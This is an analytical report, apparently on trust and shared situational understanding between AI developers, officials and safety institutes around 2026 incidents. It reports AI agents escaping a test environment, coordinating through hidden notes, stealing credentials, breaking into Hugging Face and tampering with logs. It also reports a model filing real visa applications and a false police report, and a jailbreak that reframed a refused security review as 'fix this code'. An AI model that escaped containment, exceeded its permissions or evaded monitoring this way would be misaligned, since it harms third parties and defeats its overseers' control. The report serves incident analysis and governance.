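Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he gave no reason for the restrictions. Officials later told reporters that the reasons were the jailbreak and Anthropic's failure to take it seriously. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also links the restrictions to a fear that an organization in China had obtained Mythos.

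The two sides disagree about almost everything that happened between them. The table draws on their statements to Axios and on Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Most of the speakers were anonymous, and all had an interest in defending their own side.

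| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Account from Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government agreed to the release? | Anthropic failed to honour the president's executive order of 2 June | It approved the release explicitly, or at least did not object after several notices |
| How much warning did Anthropic have? | Officials spent about 24 hours asking for a voluntary withdrawal | The first warning came on Friday, with 90 minutes to act |
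| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei would neither fix the fault nor withdraw the model | No, it disputed the danger but did not refuse to resolve it |

Both sides may have been sincere in their accounts of the release. The executive order was a week old when Fable came out. It expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement and gave agencies until August to work out how the voluntary reviews would run. With no procedure for approving a model, the two sides could easily remember differently whether a meeting had been consent or a courtesy.

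Officials complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving the company a chance, and that it had "screwed us". Officials who had defended Anthropic felt it had made fools of them, and a better safeguard would not restore their trust.

Many security professionals objected. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, and *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays her findings. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws, and it refused their request to review the code for security issues. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, and they manually turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. An attacker could use the patches to locate the flaws. But defenders need the same help, and Moussouris thought any attempt to block this workaround would only make the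 model worse for them.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter against the controls. On the Sunday evening it had over 40 signatures, including people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), and by Tuesday it had nearly 150 (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that other companies' models, including Chinese ones, could do the same work, so the controls took a tool from defenders while barely hindering attackers. An administration official partly answered this by saying that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, even a small hole in Fable's safeguards is worrying because of the capabilities they restrict.

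The government allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts its success against Amazon's technique at over 99%, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government:

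- earlier access to new models and their safeguards;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a common industry standard.

Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter seen by Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. He wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on protocols for these and future models and would report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so. In August, five senators asked the administration what standard it applied and which agencies decided.

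This settlement restored cooperation, but it relies on checking and the threat of another ban more than on trust. It may also discourage candour, because a developer that reports a fault in its own model could now see the product taken off the market worldwide within a day or so. In the engineer's calculation, *K* has become very large and *s* is unknown.

OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later is hard to interpret for the same reason. It delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, although no order required it. It may have trusted the officials' judgment, or it may have wanted to avoid what happened to Anthropic.

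### Institutes and rival companies

Developers seem to trust the safety institutes. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A company that lets outsiders look for faults in an unreleased product makes itself vulnerable to them, and Mayer and colleagues treat this behaviour as the outcome of trust. Anthropic also says it has worked with American government testers for nearly two years.

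That trust did not extend to the officials above the testers. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The wording is Anthropic's, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that their superiors considered dangerous enough to justify a ban. Those superiors apparently gave more weight to a telephone call from Amazon's chief executive than to CAISI's assessment. NDTV's list of officials in the talks includes two cabinet secretaries and the White House cyber director, but nobody from CAISI.

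The controls covered allies as well as adversaries, so British testers at AISI would have needed an American licence to keep examining Fable. Even if AISI and the developer work well together, AISI's access therefore also depends on the US government.

The events of June are mixed evidence of trust between companies. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic first about the fault they had found in its model, as good colleagues would. Jassy then told the White House, and some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Jassy also stressed that he was worried about every developer's models, so he may not have intended to single out Anthropic. But the next company that finds a fault in a partner's model, or learns of one in its own, will remember what happened in June.

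Amazon and Anthropic were cooperating again within three weeks. They began working with Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs and how easy the technique is to discover. Companies that doubt each other's motives can still use such a scale, because they need to trust only each other's measurements.

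### Trust inside the companies

The night engineer first needs her own employer's trust. In October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Colleagues who were not involved in the decision have to guess whether the three were dismissed for breaking a legitimate rule or for pressing a safety concern too hard.

A modest suspicion can change how colleagues behave. Suppose an engineer used to put the chance that she would be backed for stopping a run at 0.7, but would put it at 0.3 if she were sure the company punished people for safety work. If *p* is the probability she gives to the company having done so, her new estimate is 0.7 − 0.4*p*. In the earlier example she needed more than 0.6 to stop a run, so she will leave the agents running once *p* reaches 0.25, even though she still sees a 0.75 chance that the company behaved properly.

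These numbers are invented, and dismissing researchers is not the same as dismissing someone for stopping a run. A company must also be able to dismiss safety staff who break its rules. But it often cannot publish the evidence in a personnel case, so its explanation may not reassure anyone. It would be more convincing if it promised in writing, before any dispute, that nobody would suffer for stopping a run in good faith, and let someone outside the management chain judge whether the person had acted in good faith. It would help even more if staff knew of a colleague who had stopped a run needlessly and kept her job.

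### Assessors and auditors in place of trust

Parties that do not trust each other can rely on checks instead. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a frontier developer with agreed access to its models, data and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such assessors, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study how they work. Anthropic had already agreed in June to assign technical staff to work with government testers before major releases. That arrangement is narrower because it covers only testing periods, not the company's everyday work.

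Officials who doubt a developer's word could rely on an assessor's, provided they trust the assessor and know what it may see and publish. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious undisclosed fault. If the assessor would find and report such a fault nine times out of ten, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2%. If the developer can remove two thirds of such findings before publication, the official would learn of a fault only three times in ten, and a clean report would lower the chance only to about 15%.

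Developers have good reasons to redact some things, such as trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The official is still better off if the assessor can say that something is missing, because the official then knows to ask about it.

An assessor also has a reason to be lenient if its agreement is short and the developer decides whether to renew it. If it sees only the final model, it will miss faults that appear during training. The most valuable term of an agreement may be private contact with staff, since an engineer who expects no support from her managers could tell the assessor. This could also backfire if she thinks her managers will find out who talked.

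An assessor could be especially useful in the first hours of a crisis. On 12 June, Anthropic said that other models could do what Fable had done, and officials did not believe it. An assessor already inside the company and accepted by both sides could have run Amazon's prompts on several models that afternoon. The results might have narrowed the argument before Lutnick sent his letter, though they would not have settled whether Mythos was too dangerous to release.

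The White House Accord of 29 September extends outside checks to the signatories' internal controls. Since it is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, although the Super Intelligence Force's deadline for an external auditor adds some pressure. The accord does not cover Amazon, whose warning set off the June episode, and it does not specify who may stop a model in an emergency.

The accord also did not end the existing quarrel. Anthropic's leader signed it four days after the appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. The Department of War's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities fell on the following day, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The accord is better evidence that both sides wanted to be seen cooperating than that either trusted the other.

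### A verdict for each relationship

Trust is strongest between developers and safety institutes. Developers give the institutes unreleased models to test, and the institutes' reported findings suggest that they respect the developers' ability. But the evidence comes mainly from one company, and neither side has yet had to rely on the other during an emergency. This trust would probably support a narrow agreement, such as one letting an institute confirm that a jailbreak is severe.

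Anthropic and American officials lack the trust needed to delegate authority to each other in a crisis. Officials respect the company's ability but doubt its integrity and goodwill, and Anthropic has good reason to doubt theirs. They can still cooperate under threat or under detailed terms, but neither could safely leave a fast decision to the other's discretion. It is unclear whether OpenAI and the other developers have the necessary trust with officials, because they have mostly complied and could have done so out of either trust or fear.

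AI companies trust each other's technical findings enough to draft standards together. They have much less reason to trust each other's motives, since each gains when a competitor's model goes offline. A company would probably consider a competitor's warning, but a request to shut down a model would need supporting evidence.

Managers at AI companies must already trust their engineers' ability to some extent, or they could not run these systems at night. There is much less evidence on the more important question of whether engineers expect the company to back them. Until OpenAI has asked its engineers, the dismissals there are a reason to assume that some of them do not.

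## How separate teams come to share a picture, and how they lose it

Suppose the night engineer stops the run while the security team is still tracing what the agents have reached, and the team can't finish the trace. She and the team may trust each other completely, but they lack shared understanding, which is agreement on what is happening, what the problem is and what outcome they want.

### Data, displays and understanding

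The engineer and the security team might even have been reading the same logs. The U.S. Army distinguishes four levels of meaning: data, information, knowledge and understanding. A log line that records a request to an outside address is data. Sorting such lines by address and hour gives information. Knowledge comes from analysis, which might show that the address belongs to a hospital and that the requests are password guesses. Understanding takes judgment, in this case that the agents are breaking in and the next guess may succeed. Two organizations that exchange logs share only data, and they may draw different information, knowledge and understanding from it.

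A common operational picture is a display or report that gives several teams the same relevant facts. It can be a paper map with overlays. The Pentagon once defined it as "a single identical display", but Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) describes a move towards user-defined displays. The aim was for people to look at different things, combine their views and all understand what was happening. The Army's 2019 definition also lets users tailor the display, provided they draw on common data. Tailoring reduces clutter, but users can't assume that their colleagues see the same things they do.

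These pictures also go out of date. Reports arrive late or contain errors, enemies deceive, and the situation changes while staff are still putting the picture together. The Army therefore prefers an incomplete report now to a complete one that arrives too late to use.

Shared understanding includes things a display cannot show, such as the purpose of the operation and possible ways of solving the problem. It is slow to build and easily lost, so the Army warns commanders not to assume they have it. It also differs slightly at each level of command. The director may be thinking about the company's customers while the engineer is thinking about one cluster of machines. The Army accepts these differences and considers it more important to agree on the outcome than on how to reach it.

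That works well when subordinates have separate areas to look after, but less well when two teams act on the same thing, as the engineer and the security team did. Both wanted the agents contained, but stopping the run and tracing it were incompatible. They also needed to agree on who would act first. The Army makes a similar exception for operations such as air assaults, which need close timing and therefore tighter control.

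People are bad at noticing that they have misunderstood each other. In *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, Payne tells a second-hand story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who ended a briefing by asking whether everyone understood. They all said yes, then asked for clarification as soon as he left the room. Most people have probably seen something similar in meetings. Payne blames a lack of trust, since the officers were afraid to look confused.

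Having the subordinate explain the plan is more reliable. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman what he wanted done in the South, left the method to him and asked for his plan. Sherman replied within a week and restated the purpose in his own words, including that he must keep the Confederate general Joseph Johnston too busy to send troops elsewhere, so Grant could see what Sherman had understood. As a quicker check, the Joint Staff J7 paper recommends that commanders try a statement of intent on a few readers before issuing it, because readers may understand something very different from what the commander meant.

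### Seeing the same thing and reading it differently

In 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley published a theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around her. The theory, now standard in aviation, describes three levels of awareness. At the first, a person perceives the relevant things, such as aircraft, speeds and warning lights. At the second, she understands what they mean for her goals. At the third, she predicts what they will do next.

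Two teams can agree completely at the first level and differ at the second. The engineer and a colleague at a safety institute might both see 400 requests an hour to an outside server. She takes them for an attack because she knows the agents have no legitimate reason to contact that server, while he takes them for a test because his institute often arranges such tests. She therefore projects that the agents will get in and spread, and he projects that they will stop when the test ends. He needs to know that nobody has arranged a test tonight. Sending him more log lines won't help, because he already agrees with her about the log.

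Some researchers have objected that "loss of situation awareness" explains little. After an accident, an investigator can always say that the crew had lost it, and the accident may be the only evidence. Endsley partly answered this objection by freezing flight simulations at random moments, blanking the screens, asking pilots what was happening and comparing their answers with the truth. A company and an institute could do the same in an exercise, asking both teams the same questions and also comparing the teams' answers with each other. Questions about what will happen in the next half hour would probably reveal more than questions about what is on the screen.

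### Shared mental models

Some expert teams coordinate while barely speaking. Researchers who watched them proposed that their members have similar ideas of how the task works, who does what and in what order things usually happen. These ideas are called mental models. A nurse who shares the surgeon's model hands over the next instrument before being asked. Teams can also rely on transactive memory, in which members know different things and each knows who knows what.

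*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies, covering 3,738 groups in total, that had measured one of these or something close to it. Some researchers asked team members to rate how closely pairs of concepts from their task were related, then computed how much their answers overlapped. Others compared members' answers with an expert's, since a team can share a model that is wrong. Others asked people whether they understood each other.

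After correction for unreliable measurement, the combined measures correlated at 0.43 with how well members worked together and 0.38 with how well the team performed. The correlation with performance was 0.31 when researchers used objective results, such as a simulation score, and 0.44 when somebody rated the team. Raters may give credit to a team that looks well coordinated, so the lower figure is probably safer to rely on. Team members' behaviour and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding shared knowledge raised this to 18.4%.

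In the 2010 review, knowing who knew what predicted team performance better than having similar mental models did (correlations of 0.44 against 0.32). *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) extended the review to 128 studies, and the order reversed (0.29 against 0.39). The overall correlation with performance barely moved, at 0.35. Oddly, the update reports 4,943 teams in total but 7,775 in the analysis of performance alone. It seems reasonable to conclude that both kinds of knowledge help, and to ignore the ranking.

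*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), a review of 23 studies, found that measures of shared understanding predicted how people worked together only if they captured how those people organized their knowledge. This is another reason not to rely on asking people whether they understand.

All this research concerns single teams, many of them students in laboratories, so it is only indirect evidence about separate organizations. Separate organizations have less common training and fewer chances to correct each other. Each also holds more information that the others lack, and groups handle such information badly. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 25 years of experiments on this problem and found that groups talk far more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows. Groups that had to combine their members' separate knowledge to find the right answer were about eight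 times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information.

### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The 19-person crew of an AWACS, a radar plane, was controlling the airspace, and part of their job was to prevent friendly fire.

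The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone to protect the Kurds. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff to meetings. The times of the main events come from the official inquiry and from *Friendly Fire*, a book by Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations.

| Time | Event | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| 9:21 | The Black Hawks tell the AWACS that they are entering the zone | The controller for aircraft in transit knows |
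| 9:54 | They report leaving the town of Zakhu for Irbil | The same controller knows |
| After 10:10 | They enter mountains and fade from radar | Their route is no longer visible on the AWACS screens |
| 10:20 | The F-15s enter the zone and check in | Nobody tells them about the helicopters |
| 10:22 | The lead F-15 pilot reports a radar contact | The controller for the zone sees nothing there |
| 10:25 | He reports it again | The controller confirms a radar return but does not say whose it is |
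| 10:28 | He flies past and identifies two Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq flew | The AWACS acknowledges his report |
| 10:30 | Both fighters fire | |

The AWACS crew had all the facts needed to prevent the attack, but no single member put them together. The helicopter crews could not hear the F-15s because they had stayed, as usual, on the radio frequency for aircraft in transit, and their radios could not have joined the F-15s' jam-resistant channel anyway. The F-15s also sent electronic queries that friendly aircraft answer automatically. For one of these queries, the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told their crews that they needed a different one inside it.

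The pilots' mistake was at Endsley's second level. They correctly perceived two helicopters but took them for Iraqi ones. One reason was a written rule that fighters must search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered it. Army helicopters had long been going in ahead of the fighters, and many people knew this, but the F-15 pilots did not, so in their mental model no friendly helicopter could be there. The Black Hawks also carried external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds.

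The wingman had a chance to correct his leader. After his own pass, he radioed that he could see two helicopters. His leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds, when the wingman had only confirmed that they were there. The leader also read too much into the controller's reply at 10:25, which only reported what the controller perceived.

Snook explains the accident by what he calls practical drift. Each group had adapted the written rules to its own daily work, which did no harm as long as the groups rarely depended on each other. On the morning of the accident, each group relied on the others to follow rules they had quietly abandoned. If he is right, shared understanding can decay without anyone noticing, because routine work doesn't test it. Only one officer, the senior director of the AWACS crew, faced a court-martial, and he was acquitted.

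This explanation benefits from hindsight. Investigators knew which radio call mattered, while the crew heard it among many others. Drift is also common in organizations that have no disasters, so it cannot be used to predict where the next one will happen. But the explanation does suggest an easy precaution, which is to ask people in neighbouring teams what they think the rules are and compare their answers with what each team does.

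Three years before, an American corps in Saudi Arabia had shown how a shared radio channel can help subordinates act quickly. According to the Army's account, the corps commander heard by radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Two of his subordinates were listening on the same channel. Within seconds, before the commander had given an order, one told him that he had alerted two battalions of attack helicopters, and the other that he had ordered a unit forward to find the enemy. The two had also trained together, so the shared channel does not fully explain their speed.

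### Controllers and air defenders, 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could see the hijacked airliners, or at least knew where they had been, while the military had the fighters. The first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report describes when the Northeast Air Defense Sector, the military unit that would have to intercept the airliners, learned about each flight.

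| Flight | What controllers knew first | Air defence sector heard | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | Hijacked (8:25) | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | Probably hijacked (8:55) | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | Missing from radar (8:56) | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | Sounds of a struggle (9:28) | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The sector had nine minutes' warning for American 11, its longest of the morning, and got that much only because controllers in Boston broke procedure and telephoned it directly. They were supposed to report up through the FAA to its headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon for help. The Pentagon would then seek approval and send orders down to the sector. If a message passes through five people who each need three minutes, it takes 15 minutes to arrive, and in that time an airliner at 500 miles an hour flies 125 miles. The procedure was written for hijackings in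 which the plane would remain visible and there would be time to negotiate.

The controllers in Indianapolis who lost American 77 correctly saw that it had disappeared from their screens. They concluded that it had crashed and asked for a search for wreckage, which would have been sensible on any other morning. They did not yet know about the other hijackings, although colleagues in Boston and New York did. Knowing about them would have changed the controllers' minds, but they could not have learned of them by watching their own screens more closely.

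False information travelled along the same lines as true information. At 9:21, more than half an hour after American 11 had hit the World Trade Center, Boston told the sector that the plane was still flying and heading for Washington. The Commission could not find the source of this error. The sector sent up fighters from Langley, Virginia, to meet the plane, but their orders did not give its location, and they flew east over the ocean. They were about 150 miles from Washington when American 77 hit the Pentagon. Their lead pilot later told the Commission that when he saw the smoke, he thought of a Russian missile from the sea.

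The FAA, the Pentagon and the White House each held a conference call that morning. None of the calls before 10:00 included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department. An FAA representative joined the Pentagon's call at 10:17, but he had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions, so the two organizations still had no shared picture.

Superiors and subordinates also understood differently what authority had been delegated. Shortly after 10:10, Vice President Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked planes. The order reached the sector at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it on to the pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Those pilots had instructions only to identify aircraft, while leaders in Washington believed they had permission to fire. Other fighters took off from Andrews,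 a base near the capital, with permission to fire relayed by the Secret Service. For a time, two groups of fighters defended the same city under different rules, and the vice president did not know about the Andrews fighters.

A better picture might not have saved anyone, because nine minutes is very little time and no pilot had shoot-down authority before United 93 crashed. The passengers who fought back on that flight had learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes, and those two or three facts let them understand their situation sooner than the air defenders did.

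### A task force in Iraq

General Stanley McChrystal took command of America's most secretive special operations forces in 2003. *Team of Teams*, a 2015 book he wrote with three co-authors, describes how his task force hunting al-Qaeda in Iraq kept losing time when one team handed work to another. Commandos would seize documents and phones in a raid and send them back in sacks, which might then lie unopened while the information went stale. Each team was excellent at its own job but knew little about the next team's.

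McChrystal made two main changes. The first was a video briefing on operations and intelligence, held six days a week and open to intelligence agencies, embassies and other partners as well as his own units. Speakers gave a short update and then discussed it with him in front of everyone, so that a junior analyst could hear how the commander reasoned. The briefing lasted up to two hours, and in time about 7,000 people took part.

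The second was an exchange of people. Commandos spent months inside units from other services, and he sent liaison officers to partner agencies. He wanted commanders to choose people they did not want to lose. The Army similarly holds that liaison officers need their commander's full confidence and can pass information directly, bypassing layers of headquarters. The FAA did the opposite when it put an uninformed official on the Pentagon's call.

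The briefing took up a lot of working time. If 7,000 people attend for two hours a day, six days a week, they spend 84,000 hours a week, which is the work of nearly 1,200 people on twelve-hour shifts over the same six days. A person who gives up two hours of a twelve-hour shift must get 20% more done in each remaining hour to make up for it. Less time was lost if some people worked while they listened. The J7 paper warns that when headquarters want too much contact, subordinates spend time preparing briefings, and visits from several senior officers can leave them with conflicting messages.

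McChrystal reports that raids rose from 18 a month in August 2004 to about 300 a month two years later, without a comparable increase in staff. He also let subordinates approve more operations themselves. He had expected this to make decisions faster but slightly worse, and says they turned out both faster and better. If the briefing accounted for even a small part of the increase in raids, it was worth the time it took.

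It is hard to say how much the briefing contributed, because the task force also gained more surveillance aircraft, better means of tracking phones and two years' practice over the same period. There was no similar force without the briefing to compare it with, and the main witness is McChrystal, the commander who introduced it and later sold advice on management. The number of raids also measures activity rather than results. The task force found al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who died in an air strike in June 2006, yet violence kept rising for months. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro's *Testing the Surge* (2012) argued that violence fell in 2007 because extra American troops arrived while Sunni tribes were changing sides. McChrystal's changes plausibly sped up the task force, but the evidence does not show that they did much to change the course of the war.

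McChrystal could order his own units to join the daily call and to give up their best people. His outside partners joined by choice, and he had to win them over by sharing his own information first. AI companies and governments would also join by choice, and given their rivalries, a daily call for all of them would probably produce only guarded statements. Exchanging one or two respected engineers between a developer and a safety institute requires only those two organizations to agree, and would give each someone who could explain at any hour what the other was seeing.

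## Who knew what, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

Two organizations can be in direct contact and still lack a shared understanding of an incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced a break-in. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the break-in had affected its data.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew

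OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives dates for most of what happened. The agents came from training runs and from tests such as ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran both in an environment it thought was isolated, and turned off some safeguards during the hacking tests to see what the models could do. The agents discovered they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had given them access to.

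| Date | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, one internal team sees the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the notes, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows a crash of Artifactory | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control, but their leaders do not learn what the notes mean |
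| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public knows of the attack but not who did it |
| 19 July | A third alert | OpenAI sees odd behaviour in ExploitGym but no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both learn that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
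| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | The public knows |

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents took anything from Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were exchanging notes and using Artifactory to move around the network. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the situation fairly well but misjudged what would happen next. Perhaps the hacking looked normal to them because it came from a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

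One team saw the notes in May and the on-call staff saw them in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate their significance in early July. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognizing it can take several specialist teams. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

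OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

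Each company therefore had only part of the explanation. OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers earlier that month, and Hugging Face knew what its intruder had touched. They might have connected these facts in their conversation on 17 July if OpenAI had mentioned the takeover, or if Hugging Face had already found the server's name and asked about it. But OpenAI was asking about its data as a customer and had no obvious reason to bring up a problem in its research network.

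The agents had more information about each other's work than OpenAI's staff did. They posted stolen credentials and techniques that worked where agents in other tests could find them, so their notes functioned much like a common operational picture.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a machine in OpenAI's cloud. They also captured the answer to their test challenge, three minutes before the responders acted.

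### What outsiders could see

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. They also say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board and reports that some tried to tamper with logs.

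The limits of the investigation matter more than the redactions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. The review period began on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the team that saw the notes in May, the decision of 27 June not to stop and the second alert on 5 July. For these, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account, which is frank in places. The outside review examined the agents' behaviour and did not check how OpenAI's staff had handled the earlier warnings.

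California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that his complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the company's reply that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, and the gap could mean either that OpenAI concealed incidents or that it defined them more broadly for investigators than for the public.

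### Two slower cases

The Hugging Face attack came to light faster than the year's other main incidents. An OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites this breach and a May incident involving the software library service RubyGems as examples of the risk of underreporting.

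Anthropic's case began with a test in which a model had to fill out a practice copy of a U.S. government form. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report that relays Axios, dates the discovery to late September. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The RMF24 report also mentions a false murder report that the model sent to Philadelphia police.

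The next table compares the three cases. Where only the month is public, the delay is a range. "Late September" means 21 to 30 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | 18 June | May and August |
| Developer's decisive detection | 19 July | August | Late September |
| Developer traces it to its own agents | 20 July | August | Late September |
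| Victim told | 20 July | 10 September | 8 October |
| Government told | No date in OpenAI's timeline | 10 September | 8 October |
| Delay from event to tracing | 9 days | 44–74 days | 113–152 days (May), 21–60 days (August) |
| Delay from tracing to telling the victim | Same day | 10–40 days | 8–17 days |
| Total delay | 9 days | 84 days | 130–160 days (May), 38–68 days (August) |

In all three cases, more than half of the delay came before the developer knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within five days, and without its announcement OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the stolen credentials to an attack. A victim that doesn't notice an attack depends entirely on the developer to discover it. CNA reports that some other breakouts became public only after independent researchers found them.

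Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google are harder to date. Reports link them to tests by Irregular, a firm that evaluates the hacking abilities of models, and claim that Irregular told the companies in late July, weeks before they disclosed anything. That date is unconfirmed, so it can't be used to calculate the delay. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has described its own incidents involving Irregular and AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If the claim about July is true, a contractor knew of trouble at several rival companies before governments or the public did. A testing firm with several clients may be the first to see the same failure at more than one of them, so it needs to know whom it may tell.

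### Unlike thresholds and no common scale

Companies that see the same kinds of incidents can report them differently. Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents in a year, of which 20 are minor, 12 moderate, six serious and two severe. If one reports only serious and severe incidents, officials hear of eight. If the other also reports moderate ones, they hear of 20. The second company looks two and a half times as accident-prone, but only because it reports more.

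OpenAI is writing internal severity levels that will cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents, and the defeat of other organizations' security controls. It also plans to decide who may pause or end a run, which would have helped the on-call staff on 27 June. But if every developer writes its own levels, other developers and officials will have little idea what one developer means by "level 3".

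The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began to establish common definitions on 16 October, when they published ten voluntary practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes them. The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

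The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both seem to fit the definition. What OpenAI's responders found on 5 July, before any outsider had suffered serious harm, also seems to fit. The notes in May might have been only a near-miss, since OpenAI had given the agents the access they used to write them.

The definition does not cover everything that worries officials. It treats an action as instructed if an adversary caused it, for example by hiding commands in a text that the agent reads. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak by a user is not a control incident. The definition would therefore exclude the flaw in safeguards that led the government to ban Fable in June, even though the ban was the most drastic official response of the year. The scale that Amazon, Anthropic and others are drafting covers jailbreaks but not escapes, so officials would need both the definition and the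 scale.

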